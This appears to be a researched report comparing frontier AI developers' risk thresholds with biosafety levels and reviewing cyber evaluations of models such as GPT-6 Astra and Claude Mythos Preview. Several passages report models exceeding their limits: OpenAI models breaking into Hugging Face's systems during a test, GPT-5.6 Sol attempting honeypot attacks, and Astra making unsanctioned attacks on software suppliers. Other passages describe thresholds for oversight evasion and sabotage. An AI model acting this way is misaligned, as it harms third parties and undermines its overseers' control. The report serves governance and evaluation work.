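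In October 2024, Anthropic redefined an ASL as a group of safeguards and used separate capability thresholds to describe what a model could do. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* divided each ASL into two parts. The Deployment Standard covered misuse by people with access to the model, and the Security Standard covered theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. ASL-2 security had to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 security had to protect the weights against non-state attackers in general, and ASL-4 security was to protect them against states.

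This made the AI scale more like the biological one, with the same risk that readers would assume the numbers matched, a mistake WHO had complained about. A model that crossed the threshold named CBRN-3, for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, needed both ASL-3 standards. A model that crossed AI R&D-4, for automating the work of a junior researcher, needed only ASL-3 security, along with a written case that identified the risks from models pursuing goals their developer did not intend and explained how Anthropic had reduced those risks to acceptable levels. A threshold numbered 4 could therefore require a standard numbered 3, much as a risk group 3 bacterium can require BSL-2.

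Anthropic also changed what each level required while keeping the same numbers. In October 2024 it removed a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy. In May 2025 it narrowed ASL-3 security. The standard already did not cover highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that a jailbreak was a more likely way for many people to get weapons help from an unguarded one. The argument is reasonable, but the change meant that "ASL-3 security" covered fewer attackers at the end of that month, when Anthropic had first applied ASL-3 to a model, than at the beginning.

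By March 2025, Anthropic was losing confidence in the levels. That month it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be close to a dangerous threshold in biology and far from one in AI research, and a single scale could not show both.

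The February 2026 rewrite reduced the role of ASLs much further. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic uses the term only for safeguards it already has in place. It promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections" against chemical and biological weapons. These protections include classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs), access controls and rewards for reporting jailbreaks. For more capable models, Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that the risk is under control, because it found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid". Its recommendations use SL4, a level on a scale from the research organisation RAND, as shorthand for stronger security, rather than ASL-4.

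WHO and Anthropic both moved from fixed levels to case-by-case assessment for similar reasons. One drawback, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that two developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Laboratories that follow WHO's guidance also make their own judgements, but they share a written set of core requirements. AI developers have no equivalent that they all accept, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its own industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

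### How far the analogy holds

US universities and Anthropic both assign safety levels to their own work. At a US university, the scientist in charge of a project usually proposes the biosafety level. The University of Montana's *Biosafety Manual* requires researchers to do this in an application to the institution's biosafety committee. WHO describes such a committee as an independent review group, but it reports to the institution's senior management. At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision. Unlike a university, which cannot rewrite the definition of BSL-3 when a project falls short of it, Anthropic can change what ASL-3 requires with its board's approval, and has done so.

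Laboratories also know more about their hazards in advance. By 1976 the microbiologist Robert Pike had collected 3,921 cases of infections caught in laboratories, about 4.4% of them fatal, according to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*. Nobody has a comparable record of disasters caused with AI models, so developers have to infer the danger from tests. They usually learn what a model can do only after training it. People may later find prompts and tools that get more out of the same model, whereas a frozen bacterium will have much the same properties next year. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore required a new assessment once six months' worth of such improvements had built up.

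Under both biosafety levels and AI safety levels, a lack of evidence does not count as evidence of safety, which is perhaps the most useful thing the two systems have in common. Florida State University reproduces NIH's warning that an agent missing from the higher risk groups does not automatically belong to risk group 1. Close relatives of BSL-4 agents stay at BSL-4 until there is enough evidence to move them. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would likewise treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

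Pathogens and models escape in different ways. A virus copies itself inside a host, so one careless moment can start an outbreak. A model does not infect its users, but someone who steals its weights can copy them perfectly and store them without a freezer or laboratory skill. WHO treats accidents as a matter of biosafety and theft as a matter of biosecurity, and the ASL Security Standards mostly resemble biosecurity. A model that could copy itself between computers without help would be more like a virus. Under Anthropic's first policy, early signs of that ability would trigger stricter safeguards, but in October 2024 the company decided that the abilities it had described should prompt more testing rather than ASL-3.

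The Deployment Standard has no close counterpart in biosafety. A BSL-4 laboratory keeps Ebola sealed in and admits only a few trained people, whereas an AI developer sells access to its model, possibly to millions of strangers, and relies on safeguards to block dangerous uses. A closer comparison might be a pharmacy that sells a useful but hazardous chemical and checks what each customer wants it for. ASL-3 deployment safeguards can work well without providing anything like biological containment.

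Physical containment does little to stop a trusted person who means harm. *Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule* (2009) reports that BSL-4 laboratories had gone more than 30 years without a clinical infection. But it was written after investigators had linked a laboratory worker to the 2001 anthrax attacks, which raised concern about insiders. The insiders whom Anthropic left out of ASL-3 security present much the same problem. The company's 2026 recommendations cover malicious employees with the highest levels of access, but only once AI can automate research on a large scale.

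Outside inspection is stronger in biology than in AI, but uneven. The US manual is only advice, but laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government. CDC and APHIS's *Select Agents and Toxins Biosafety/Biocontainment Plan Guidance* (2017) explains the safety plans that federal rules require of these laboratories. Outside experts also review the procedures of BSL-4 laboratories as part of the approval process. Oversight looks weaker elsewhere. King's College London's *Global Biolabs Report 2023* found that a boom in BSL-4 construction had not yet brought stronger oversight. Of the 27 countries with such laboratories, only one had comprehensive national legislation on research that others could misuse.

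Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures. It must get a full outside review of its reasoning about risk only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one. The reviewers may publish their criticisms, which is a strength, but they have no power to shut anything down.

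Anthropic has argued both for and against the analogy. In its 2025 policy, it defended graded standards as a way to keep safeguards in proportion to risk, so that weaker models didn't need the safeguards meant for stronger ones, and as something other companies and regulators could adopt. Numbered levels also let a company commit before it knows which product the commitment will delay. Anthropic later objected that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat steps and that nobody can list the right controls for models that don't exist yet. One reply to the second objection is that biosafety laboratories managed to use fixed levels while revising the manual every few years, though they had far more time between revisions than AI developers do.

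Another objection is that the name can mislead outsiders. "ASL-3" suggests a standard like "BSL-3", which brings to mind a room with controlled airflow and a manual that the laboratory did not write. But the company that has to meet the ASL-3 requirements also sets them, and a reader needs the date of the policy to know what they were. Two models with very different abilities can both have ASL-3 safeguards, yet people may also read the number as a danger score of three out of four.

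## What does each developer mean by words such as High and Critical?

OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. Google DeepMind sorts them into Tracked and Critical Capability Levels, and Anthropic describes its thresholds without severity labels. The current definitions are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

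OpenAI's definitions date from April 2025, the oldest of the three, and the company plans to replace them. In August 2026 it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The old wording still applied on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) repeated it almost word for word to explain GPT-6 Astra's rating. At the end of September, the company was still drafting a separate framework for documenting the safety of training runs, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

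### OpenAI's High and Critical

Both of OpenAI's labels depend on the term "severe harm", which OpenAI defines in a footnote to its framework as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The NotPetya attack of 2017, often called the costliest cyberattack in history, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate, so it would have had to do at least ten times as much to meet the economic threshold. OpenAI says it set the threshold this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with lesser harms.

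A High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". The labels therefore differ in the type of danger as well as the amount. For example, a model that made a familiar kind of attack ten times as common would fit the general definition of High, no matter how much total damage those attacks did.

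OpenAI applies the labels in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tracks an ability this way only if it can measure the ability and identify a plausible path from it to severe harm. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and people must not already be able to cause it with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. Help with nuclear and radiological weapons did not meet all these criteria, so OpenAI only researches it and sets no High or Critical level for it. Readers therefore cannot infer how much a model knows about nuclear weapons from the lack of a High rating in its system card.

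In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations. It is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- Using tools but with no human intervention, it can find flaws and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and a hardened system is one whose owners have strengthened it against attack.
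- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from beginning to end.

The second condition fits OpenAI's general definition of Critical well, because it requires new strategies. The first fits less well, because skilled people already write zero-day exploits for hardened systems, and a model that did the same would mainly add speed and scale. OpenAI reasons that a single person who could exploit all software might cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself. That seems a good enough reason to worry about such a model, but it makes "no ready precedent" a poor guide to what the company counts as Critical in practice.

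The first condition also leaves two terms undefined. "Critical systems" presumably means systems that society depends on, such as a power grid, and is unrelated to the Critical label. "All severity levels" seems to refer to a scale for software flaws, but the framework does not specify CVSS or any other scale. It also does not give a number for "many". As a result, two careful testers could agree on every exploit a model had written and still disagree about whether the model was Critical.

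Because either condition is enough, the label alone does not show which one a model has met. OpenAI publicly describes Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, which corresponds to the first condition.

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI's High level concerns novices and known threats, and its Critical level concerns new threats or full automation. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the CDC's Class A, which includes anthrax and smallpox. It is also Critical if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the entire process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human help. OpenAI says the first ability could lead to millions of deaths, whereas its definition of severe harm starts at thousands.

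OpenAI's labels for AI self-improvement describe how much a model can contribute to AI research, not weapons, attacks, deaths or damage. High means that a model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer would have done in 2024. Critical means that AI can fully automate AI research. As evidence of this, OpenAI would accept either a research agent better than any human scientist or a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months. OpenAI is concerned that new dangers could appear faster than its staff could find and control them.

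A High rating means that OpenAI must have appropriate security while developing the model, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing it. A Critical rating requires such safeguards during development too. A group of OpenAI's leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards to require. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

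The framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 the company had not yet written that standard. OpenAI can therefore end the halt by deciding what protection is enough and putting it in place.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the nearest thing to such a halt so far, which came in summer 2026. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and continued smaller-scale training. It took these steps because early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical, and because other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI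 models, during a cyber test. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. The pause was more limited than a reader would expect if they took "halt further development" to mean stopping all work on the model.

### Google DeepMind's Tracked and Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind bases its thresholds on two sizes of harm, "significant" and "severe". The glossary in Google's framework defines Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) as levels at which a model, without safeguards, may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". At a Tracked Capability Level (TCL), the model may pose a heightened risk of harm that is significant but not severe. The glossary defines neither word, and the framework gives no number of deaths or dollars for either. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

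Google has one CCL and one TCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches the CCL, called CBRN uplift level 1, if it gives people or groups with low to medium resources enough help in a set of reference scenarios to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". It reaches the TCL if its help to the same people in those scenarios creates a material risk of attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. Google measures the help at both levels against a world without generative AI. The only difference between the two levels is the amount of harm, which the glossary leaves to Google's judgement.

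Cyber has a CCL but no TCL. A model reaches Cyber uplift level 1 if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause additional expected harm, again "at severe scale". The framework has no label for a model that helps with cyberattacks that would do significant but not severe harm, though Google says it may add tracked levels for more risks later. Google considers the risk from a model that has reached no TCL or CCL acceptable under this framework, but Google's other safety practices still apply.

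Google does set an alert threshold just before each CCL. A model that reaches this threshold may reach the CCL in the foreseeable future, so Google assesses how close the model is and prepares a response. This gives Google some notice in cybersecurity, but the threshold marks closeness to severe harm rather than a lesser kind of harm.

Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" is also hard to apply, because "severe scale" could describe either the harmful event or the expected harm. Expected harm, like Heron's expected loss, is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. The attack would be severe by almost any definition, but the additional expected harm is ten deaths a year. The model has probably reached the CCL if "severe scale" describes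 the attack, but it may be far from it if the phrase describes the expected harm.

Google has four other levels. Harmful manipulation level 1, which it calls exploratory, covers a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale. A tracked level for stealth and situational awareness covers a model that understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that it might significantly undermine human control. The two remaining CCLs concern AI research. A model reaches the first if Google has used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. It reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

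Several of these names include "level 1", which is currently the highest threshold in its series because the framework has no level 2 in any area. A reader might mistake it for the mildest of several grades.

When a model reaches a CCL for misuse in CBRN weapons or cyberattacks, Google must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model outside the company. It must support its judgement that the risk is acceptable with a safety case, a structured argument that Google's own governance function reviews. A TCL calls for a similar process without the safety case. These requirements do not apply to internal use or further development, although Google also recommends stronger protection for the model's weights at a CCL. Google may consider whether rival models are as capable and less protected, in which case its own release would add less risk.

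### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's current policy names each threshold after the ability it covers. Its first weapons threshold is "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production". A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

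Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is much more specific about who receives the help. It describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading international programmes. The team wants to make a new weapon whose effects could be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse, but it has none of the few hundred or so specialists in the world who could guide the work. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace such a specialist from the design of the agent to its release. Anthropic compares the team's abilities using the model with what it could do using only the best AI models of 2023.

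A tester can use these details, unlike the phrase "severe scale", to decide which people to recruit and what to ask them to attempt. The tester must still judge whether a model that helps with nine steps out of ten has replaced the specialist. Anthropic's definition requires the team to be able to complete the whole process, so strong help with most of the steps might not be enough.

The threshold for automated research covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now Anthropic tests only AI research. It would consider the threshold crossed in either of two cases:

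- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- AI progress reaches double the rate that Anthropic would otherwise expect, and double the fastest rate seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The automation of research must be a plausible and substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

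Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency both triple in a normal year, giving 3 × 3 = 9 times as much effective computing. A year at double the rate would bring 9 × 9 = 81 times as much. Anthropic would not count a case in which AI made up for a slowdown elsewhere and the overall pace stayed the same, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

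A fourth threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage if they had the wrong goals. The sabotage would have to make a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it has no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity. A model could become much better at hacking without crossing any threshold in the policy. Anthropic could still cover hacking in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The reports must cover the four threats above, and Anthropic can add others by its own criteria. It also says that its usage policy and other research deal with risks outside the framework.

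Crossing a threshold does not automatically stop work at Anthropic either. The company lists its own planned safeguards beside stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry. If a model has crossed the automated-research threshold, Anthropic promises to delay development or release in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, every competitor that has one, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, and Anthropic would wait until its own protection was at least as good. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

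### How the three sets of thresholds line up

The thresholds match best for biological weapons. OpenAI's High, Google's CBRN Critical Capability Level (CCL) and Anthropic's non-novel threshold all concern relatively ordinary people or groups who get help with a dangerous weapon. OpenAI's Critical and Anthropic's novel threshold both concern skilled people who use AI to create something new. Google has no separate level for new weapons, so its "Critical" is closest to OpenAI's High.

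The developers' definitions match only approximately. OpenAI considers a person's training, while Google considers their resources, and someone with little training can have plenty of money. The baselines also differ. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is the most recent because it takes into account the AI models of 2023.

The definitions for AI research differ in how much acceleration they require. Anthropic's second test requires progress at twice the normal rate, while part of OpenAI's definition of Critical requires five times the 2024 rate. By Anthropic's arithmetic, a full year at double the rate would multiply effective computing by 81, and a year at five times the rate would multiply it by 9⁵, or about 59,000. OpenAI, however, counts generations of models and requires the pace for only several months. Even so, a company whose research tripled in speed because of AI could meet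 Anthropic's threshold without meeting this part of OpenAI's. Google requires a "substantial" acceleration but gives no figure.

### Other developers

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* all have editions from 2025. So does the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute that develops its own models, wrote with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The publishers may have revised the wording since.

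| Developer (2025 edition) | Labels | What the top label means | What it triggers | Numbers attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Moderate, High, Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario that could end in catastrophe, and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough in the planned release | Meta stops development and limits access to a few experts | None |
| Microsoft | Low, Medium, High, Critical | The highest of four levels of risk from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous AI | The strongest security, and safeguards that bring the rating down to Medium or Low before release; a pause if Microsoft cannot control the risk | None |
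| Amazon | Critical Capability Threshold | For example, the model lets a non-expert reliably produce and use a CBRN weapon | No public release without adequate safeguards | None |
| xAI | No severity words; limits on test results | No top label | xAI aims to meet the limits before release | A catastrophe means more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage; the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |
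| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Green, yellow and red zones | Red means a risk beyond a line that the framework treats as intolerable | Suspension of development, release or both | None in the definitions of the zones |

xAI's limit of one in twenty measures how often the model gives a restricted answer with its safeguards on, rather than how much it knows. A model could have expert knowledge of weapons and still meet the limit by refusing almost every question. The figure has the advantage that another tester with the same questions could check it, but it would be a mistake to read it as the xAI equivalent of a capability rating.

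The Shanghai framework is easy to interpret because it replaces the usual severity words with traffic-light colors, which most readers understand. Its yellow line is an early warning, so a yellow rating means the model has passed that line but not the red one. OpenAI and Amazon have no label for a model approaching their lowest threshold.

### What "critical" means across the frameworks

OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft use Critical for the top level of a scale, with High below it. Amazon uses it for the only threshold in each area. Google uses it in both ways. Its CBRN Critical Capability Level (CCL) has a tracked level below it, while its cyber CCL has only a warning point below it. Anthropic, xAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory do not use the word as a rating for models.

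Google's use of "Critical" may have a different origin from OpenAI's. Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines a CCL as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to do so. The word may therefore be closer in meaning to the "critical" in "critical mass", the smallest amount of material that can sustain a nuclear reaction, than to the one in "critical condition". Google does not explain the name, but this reading fits a threshold that marks where severe danger begins.

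Amazon and OpenAI use "critical" differently in cybersecurity. Amazon's critical threshold covers a model that gives a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, material help in finding valuable new flaws and automating attacks on them. OpenAI's Critical covers a model that can do this work by itself across many hardened systems. Amazon's threshold looks closer to OpenAI's High, which also covers automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. If each company announced that a model had reached its critical cyber threshold, OpenAI's model would probably be the stronger one.

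The consequences of reaching these levels differ even more. Meta's Critical level requires it to stop development, and OpenAI's requires it to halt development until suitable safeguards exist. Microsoft pauses if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. Google and Amazon may continue to develop a model that has crossed a critical threshold, and may release it once they judge the safeguards adequate. Shanghai AI Laboratory does not use the word Critical, but its red zone can also require a halt.

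Meta and OpenAI also disagree about whether safeguards should affect a Critical rating. Meta uses Critical only for a risk that it cannot reduce enough for the planned release, so good safeguards would take a model out of the category. OpenAI rates a model's ability without counting its safeguards. OpenAI could therefore broadly release a model rated Critical and remain within its framework, whereas a model that Meta rated Critical under the 2025 edition of its framework could not go on sale. A reader who knows only Meta's definition might reasonably think that OpenAI had broken its own rules.

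Microsoft rates a model both before and after adding safeguards. A model could be rated Critical at first and Medium by the time it reaches customers, so a reader would need to know which rating a document refers to.

### What "severe" and "significant" mean

OpenAI gives a figure for "severe" harm, but Google does not. Anthropic prefers "catastrophic", by which it generally means the worst possible harms from advanced AI, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It says that it uses the term in its plain meaning, not a legal one, and that it addresses the figures in laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 in separate documents. That law sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

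If someone used an AI model to make a chemical weapon that killed 200 people and did little other damage, the attack would count as a catastrophe under both California's law and xAI's definition. It would fall well short of OpenAI's "severe", which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Google might call it "significant" or "severe", and it does not seem to meet Anthropic's general definition of "catastrophic". California's threshold for "catastrophic" is therefore far lower than OpenAI's threshold for "severe", even though "catastrophic" sounds worse.

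OpenAI now uses the term "severe harm" in two documents, the Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It published the second in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet California's law and the European Union's Code of Practice. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines "systemic risk" to include foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from OpenAI's most advanced models. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control (OpenAI, 2026), neither of which has a High or Critical level in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, but whether "severe harm" means thousands of deaths in an OpenAI document may depend on which framework the document refers to.

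Google uses "significant" for an amount of harm, one step below "severe". Other developers usually use it for how much a model adds to a risk. A model rated High at OpenAI "significantly" increases existing routes to severe harm, one rated High at Meta gives "significant uplift" towards a catastrophic scenario, and a model must "significantly help" people with basic training to reach Anthropic's first weapons threshold. The possible harm in all three cases is already very large, so a "significant risk" at Google is a milder finding than a "significant increase" in risk at OpenAI.

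Anthropic also uses "significant" in a third way. It promises to acknowledge when it believes its models pose "significant risks in absolute terms", even if they add little to the danger from other developers' models. Here the word describes all the remaining risk, including its likelihood, and the policy gives no figure for it. The promise is useful because it stops Anthropic from calling a risk small just because its competitors' models are equally dangerous, but readers have to rely on the company's view of how much risk is significant.

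## Would the same model get the same rating at another developer, or a year later?

GPT-6 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity by OpenAI's definition, but Anthropic would give it no cyber rating because its policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks. Google's rating would depend on how much harm Google expected the model to cause, which tests of a model's skill do not measure. A fair comparison therefore has to start from what the models did in tests. Cybersecurity offers the best evidence because testers can safely let a model carry out a full attack on a simulated network, which they cannot do with a biological weapon.

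### OpenAI's evidence for rating Astra Critical

In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating. A model qualifies for that rating if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems or carry out a new kind of attack from beginning to end. Most of the evidence OpenAI published in September concerns the first ability.

OpenAI started with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI worried that material from the benchmark had leaked into the model's training data. The company therefore built a new version from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Memorised answers may explain some of the drop,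 though the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit.

Neither score is direct evidence for a Critical rating, because both versions of the benchmark use flaws that people had already found. During the second test, however, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both and built working attacks from them. One attack escaped the browser's protective sandbox, and the other gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

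This is the right kind of evidence, but it covers only one browser and one operating system, and the threshold requires "many" systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives more reason for doubt. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gave the model 226 tasks involving real, current software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in widely used programs and mobile devices. It solved 63% of the Easy tasks, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, so Irregular's difficulty predictions were evidently rough. It solved none of the Elite tasks, and Irregular concluded that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

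The two accounts may be compatible. Irregular may mean something stricter by "fully hardened" than OpenAI means by "hardened", and OpenAI's experts may have worked with the model differently. But a cautious developer that had only Irregular's results could reasonably have left Astra at High. OpenAI's rating depends on its own expert assessments and on how it interprets "many" and "hardened".

### The UK's hardest simulated network

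On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published evidence on the whole-attack condition in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

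In the AI Security Institute's earlier simulations, the designers planted a weak route for a model to find. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had no planted route because it was meant to test whether a model could discover a route by itself. The models started without login details and were told only their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems.

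GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's November update, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model with a 75% success rate would succeed in 12 straight runs only about 3% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's result is unlikely to be luck.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads instead with the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

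Several features of the set-up made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company:

- OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not describe the public version of either model.
- Automated protection was running, but no security staff were watching the network or responding.
- The testers had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the most recent updates.
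- A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended.

The models also lacked internet access and human guidance, which a real attacker might have. The institute thinks that guidance or a bigger budget could improve the results, and it calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

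The institute says its results support OpenAI's Critical rating. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) says the institute is referring particularly to the condition about carrying out an attack from beginning to end. This matters because OpenAI's September evidence was mainly about individual flaws. But the results match that condition less well because of the set-up error, which effectively gave the models a foothold inside the network at the start. The test is therefore better evidence that they can take over a hardened network from inside than that they can break into one. The institute plans to test starting from inside and starting from outside separately in the next version.

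Even so, the results fit OpenAI's labels well. Both models that OpenAI rated Critical succeeded, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High, failed. The institute adds that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, so the gap in ability may be smaller than the gap in scores.

Cheaper models have since reached Critical. Pogorelec (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, reported in October that GPT-6.1 Terra had reached the threshold and cost less than its predecessor. In November OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical, as Thesis9 notes. The cost of a successful attack on Zero Energy fell by about 60% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but the rating cannot reflect this because OpenAI has no level above Critical. Buyers and regulators therefore need results like these to compare OpenAI's Critical models.

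Testers have agreed more about Astra's ability than about its behaviour. In OpenAI's honeypot tests, which offer a model the chance to attack infrastructure it should leave alone, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. In other simulations in September, the AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings could be right, because the tests put the models in different situations, and neither affects the Critical rating.

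### Claude and Gemini in cybersecurity

Anthropic gives no cyber grade to Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, or to its successors Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. A reader could easily mistake the missing grade for a finding that the models are weak at hacking.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes what the first of these models can do. Mythos Preview completed 73% of the institute's expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not complete Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial system.

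Mythos Preview would probably be High by OpenAI's definition. The institute saw it find and exploit flaws on its own, and automating that work is one way to reach High. The test cannot show whether the model would be Critical, because The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network. The institute said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview at a similar level. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and first rated one Critical in September, so it presumably considered GPT-5.5 High. The two models thus had different labels despite nearly equal results, because only OpenAI grades hacking.

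A model can also change while keeping its name. The AI Security Institute later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, and it completed both simulations. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the counts in the table below and reports three successes in ten attempts at Cooling Tower. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones could be due to chance, but the earlier version had never completed Cooling Tower.

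| Model | The Last Ones (weakly defended) | Zero Energy (hardened) | Developer's cyber label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Not tested | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not tested | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not tested | Presumably OpenAI's High |
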